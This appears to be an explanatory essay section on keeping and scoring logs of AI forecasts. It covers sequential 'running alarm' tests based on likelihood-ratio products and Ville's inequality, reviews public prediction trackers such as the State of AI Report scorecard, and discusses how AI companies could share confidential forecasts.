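It is hard to choose results that are worth a commitment. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then stated how each answer would change their own estimates. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions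 on two forecasting platforms. Eight people is a small sample, and the work was slow. The Forecasting Research Institute now recommends writing only one or two questions per interview.

Metaculus hosts a public version, where people forecast the risk of extinction together with four of the most informative indicators. As the indicators resolve from 2030, researchers could check whether people update as they said they would. The biosecurity forecasts discussed earlier give some reason to doubt that they will.

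AI models can suggest candidate questions with little effort, but results so far are mixed. For each of 293 prediction-market questions, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for a smaller question that would resolve within a given month and be informative about the original. It then measured how far the original question's market price moved when the smaller question resolved. Even Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Scores rose strongly with general ability, so newer models may do better. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) reports that a single run typically misses many of the cruxes that appear when researchers compare many runs of the same model. A forecaster who uses AI for this should therefore run it several times and choose from the combined list.

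### A running alarm

A forecaster who checks a model after every result needs a rule for when to stop trusting it. Ordinary significance tests assume that the number of results is fixed in advance. If the forecaster applies a 5% test after each of ten independent, normally distributed results, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

A running alarm doesn't have this problem. The forecaster chooses a rival to the current model. Before each result arrives, the forecaster uses both models to assign it a probability, given everything that has happened so far. The forecaster multiplies the likelihood ratios of the rival against the current model, and reviews the current model when the product passes 20.

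| Result | Current model's probability | Rival's probability | Likelihood ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 30% | 27% | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 10% | 31% | 3.1 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 15% | 30% | 2.0 | 23.1 |

No single result here is dramatic, and the third slightly favours the current model, but the product passes 20 at the fifth.

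The threshold comes from an argument about gambling, which Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, use as the basis for a whole branch of statistics. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on the rival each time, so that the product is the gambler's wealth. If the current model is right, the average likelihood ratio is

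Σ *p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) = 1,

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the current model and the rival give to each possible result *x*. Every bet is therefore fair, and the gambler can't expect to end with more than $1. But if the chance of ever reaching $20 were above 5%, the gambler could plan to stop there and would expect more than 0.05 × $20 = $1. So a correct model triggers the alarm at most 5% of the time, however often the forecaster looks. This result is Ville's inequality. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, which is that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is no more than one half.

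The 5% is an upper limit, and the true rate is often lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a forecaster who commits to a maximum number of results can use a threshold below 20 and detect a bad model sooner.

The alarm sounds sooner when the two models disagree more. The product would pass 20 at the fifth result if every ratio were 1.9, but only at the seventeenth if every ratio were 1.2. With a few important AI results a year, a forecaster could wait years to detect a small error.

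A product of 23 multiplies the rival's starting odds by 23. If the two models are the only options, someone who gave the rival a 10% chance at the start should now give it 72%. But both models may be wrong, so the alarm should lead to a review rather than an automatic replacement.

A single rival can catch errors in only one direction. If it predicts faster progress and progress stalls, the product shrinks towards zero and never triggers a review. The forecaster can add a second rival that predicts slower progress, split the $1 between them and watch the average of the two products. If the slower rival's product after five results is 0.1, the average is 11.6, so the forecaster would need more evidence before a review. This extra evidence is needed to watch for both overestimates and underestimates while keeping false alarms to 5%.

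A forecaster with no rival in mind can bet on the outcome percentiles. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops this approach and tries it on weather forecasts. For example, a bet could multiply the stake by 1.5 whenever the result is above the forecaster's median and by 0.5 whenever it is below. The bet is fair if the forecasts are calibrated, and eight results in a row above the median would set off the alarm.

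In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) ran such alarms on several models of inflation in the US, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models were generally well calibrated. A more elaborate family of models tended to be overconfident, and failed badly in the US during the financial crisis and in the euro area when inflation rose after the pandemic. Tests on the whole period often missed such failures, partly because forecasts that are too low for a few years and too high for the next few can look calibrated overall. Pooling Ajeya Cotra's technical forecasts for 2025 and 2026 would partly hide her errors in the same way, because the errors went in opposite directions.

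The forecaster should count records set by the same new AI model as a single result, or state their joint probability. Long forecasts also overlap. If someone makes a one-year forecast every quarter, three more are already open when the first resolves, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds for the simple product. Grob and colleagues correct for this by splitting the forecasts into separate series, four in this case, and averaging the highest product each has reached. The threshold for that average rises to 20 × *e* × ln 4, or about 75.

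### What existing trackers record

Several public trackers already do part of this work, and four of them show how differently people approach it.

| Tracker | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report scorecard | Original wording, verdict and a one-line reason for 69 predictions, with downloadable data | Probabilities and an outside grader |
| AI 2027 tracker | Status of 53 predictions from the scenario, with evidence for and against and what would change each status | Probabilities |
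| AI Forecast Ledger | Grading rule, archived sources and history of changes for 11 predictions, with a blind check by two AI models | Probabilities and a representative choice of predictions |
| Carlini's questionnaire | Each person's probabilities and 90% ranges on about 30 questions | Reasons, which are optional |

A success rate is almost impossible to interpret without probabilities. The State of AI Report's predictions include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%. That would be excellent calibration if the report had given each prediction a 50% chance, but serious overconfidence if it had given each one 80%. The report points out that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, and that predicting "nothing unusual" would score well but teach nothing. This is a fair defence, but readers could check it if each prediction had a stated probability.

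Partial hits add more uncertainty. Of ten predictions for the year to autumn 2026, the authors counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The score is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if each counts as half a hit. The authors also advise readers to be suspicious of these verdicts. Some of next year's predictions may be even harder to score. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine open forecasts, one of which is just "AGI 2027", with no definition.

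The AI 2027 tracker, which is independent of the scenario's authors, rated 27 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track in spring 2026. That share, about half, should be judged against how many the authors expected to come true, which was never all of them. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that they made themselves choose specific details they thought unlikely, such as the particular goals the scenario's AIs develop, to which they gave perhaps 10% or 20%. If they had given the 53 predictions an average probability of 30%, they should have expected about 16 to come true, and 27 would mean they had been too cautious.

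The AI Forecast Ledger has the best documentation for each verdict. The only forecast it has marked correct so far is that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky because of a bet he made with Paul Christiano. But people can accept a bet on something they think unlikely if the odds are good enough. Recording the bet as a simple prediction leaves out the odds, which are the most useful information in it.

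The questionnaire in computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) comes closest to a proper forecast log. To expose overconfidence, Carlini asked for probabilities on half of the questions and 90% ranges on the rest. Everyone who answers gets a permanent link to their answers and can choose to receive an email reminder of them each January from 2026 to 2030. Adding a box for conditional commitments and a trend line beside each range would supply most of what is missing.

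Murphy and colleagues run the LEAP surveys every month, and AI Digest runs a survey every year, which shows that people can keep such exercises going. A new log could reuse questions from these surveys so that the answers can be compared.

### How a good log can still mislead

A log's usefulness depends on its questions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* notes that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which biases any scorecard towards numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap, with AI's harms making up 20% of the topics in questions based on expert interviews but only 7% of those in the platforms' popular questions.

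In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objects that AI questions are rarely connected to a decision. One Metaculus tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, and it is hard to think of a plan that depends on the answer. An AI company can avoid this by starting from its own decisions and asking, for example, whether its next model will need stronger security. Vague concepts are harder to fix. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. Asking several overlapping questions helps, but it makes more work for everyone.

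Sempere also warns that predicting no change does well "until it doesn't". Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster scores 0.028 bits better in every year without a disaster. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, so the second forecaster will probably have the better record after a decade. When a disaster does happen, the second forecaster loses 4.3 bits relative to the first, which cancels the gains from 156 quiet years.

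The running alarm doesn't solve this. If the yearly probability of disaster is 0.1% under the current model and 2% under the rival, each quiet year multiplies the product by about 0.98. After ten quiet years it would be about 0.82, and a disaster would multiply that by 20, giving about 16.5, which is too low to trigger a review even though the current model had failed to predict a catastrophe. Forecasters should therefore also log near misses and smaller, more frequent events, such as successful AI-assisted hacks above a certain cost, because errors in a model's predictions of these will show up much sooner.

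That requires data on harm, which is much scarcer than benchmark data. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that information about what led to a serious incident is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they notice the incident. It therefore asks them to keep records before anything goes wrong. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the EU's AI Office met in July with companies that have signed the code to discuss how information about real-world use could support risk assessments.

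Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a company forecasts a 30% chance that criminals will misuse its next model in a major attack, it may add safeguards that prevent the attack, which will make the forecast look too pessimistic. The company could log one probability with the new safeguards and another without them, but only the one that matches what it did can be checked against the outcome. The log should at least record the safeguards, so that a grader doesn't treat every predicted disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm.

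For questions that resolve too late to be useful, *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, which gives a score within weeks by rewarding top forecasters for predicting each other's judgements. However, if the whole group shares a mistake, the members who share it most closely will score best, so this method can only supplement scoring against real outcomes.

Sempere worries most that nobody may have thought of the correct hypothesis about AI. Most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models, and an alarm can only test the current model against rivals that somebody has thought of. He doesn't conclude that people should give up forecasting. Scenario planning, one alternative, might rely even more on knowing in advance how events will unfold, and might offer no way to notice that every hypothesis is bad. A log at least lets people see a series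 of misses that none of the models can explain.

### What AI companies could share

AI companies have the most informative forecasts because they predict how their own models will perform before training them, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep those forecasts private. Under the EU code, companies can give ranges or probability distributions for when they expect to reach the next tier of risk, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission's AI Office receives each company's unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, along with a dated explanation of every change. Confidentiality rules cover these submissions, so the AI Office could score each company's past estimates without revealing them.

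The public could also learn a lot from outcome percentiles alone. Suppose a company reports that, in its last 20 forecasts of its own models' test scores, six results landed above its 90th percentile, when it should have expected two. If the results were independent, a calibrated company would see six or more only about 1% of the time. Outsiders would learn that the company tends to underestimate its models, but not which tests it ran, how the models scored or how it trained them.

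A company can let others check that nobody has edited its forecasts by publishing a hash of the forecast file before training begins. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the company adds random text to the file before computing the hash, outsiders can't work out the forecast by trying likely numbers. After training, the company gives the file to a grader, who computes the hash again and checks that it matches the published one. The company should also number its forecasts and state how many it has made, because otherwise it could register ten contradictory ones and reveal only the most accurate.

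Companies could also pool their forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. Pooling past errors would be at least as useful. A 95% safety margin requires 19 comparable forecasts, and few companies will have that many for any one dangerous ability. Several companies could reach that number together by sharing only the size of each error, in doublings or log-odds, if their models and tests are similar enough.

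A published average can reveal individual companies' confidential forecasts when few companies contribute. If there are only two, each can work out the other's forecast from its own. The AI Office, or another body that the companies trust, should collect the forecasts privately and publish a range only when enough companies have contributed.
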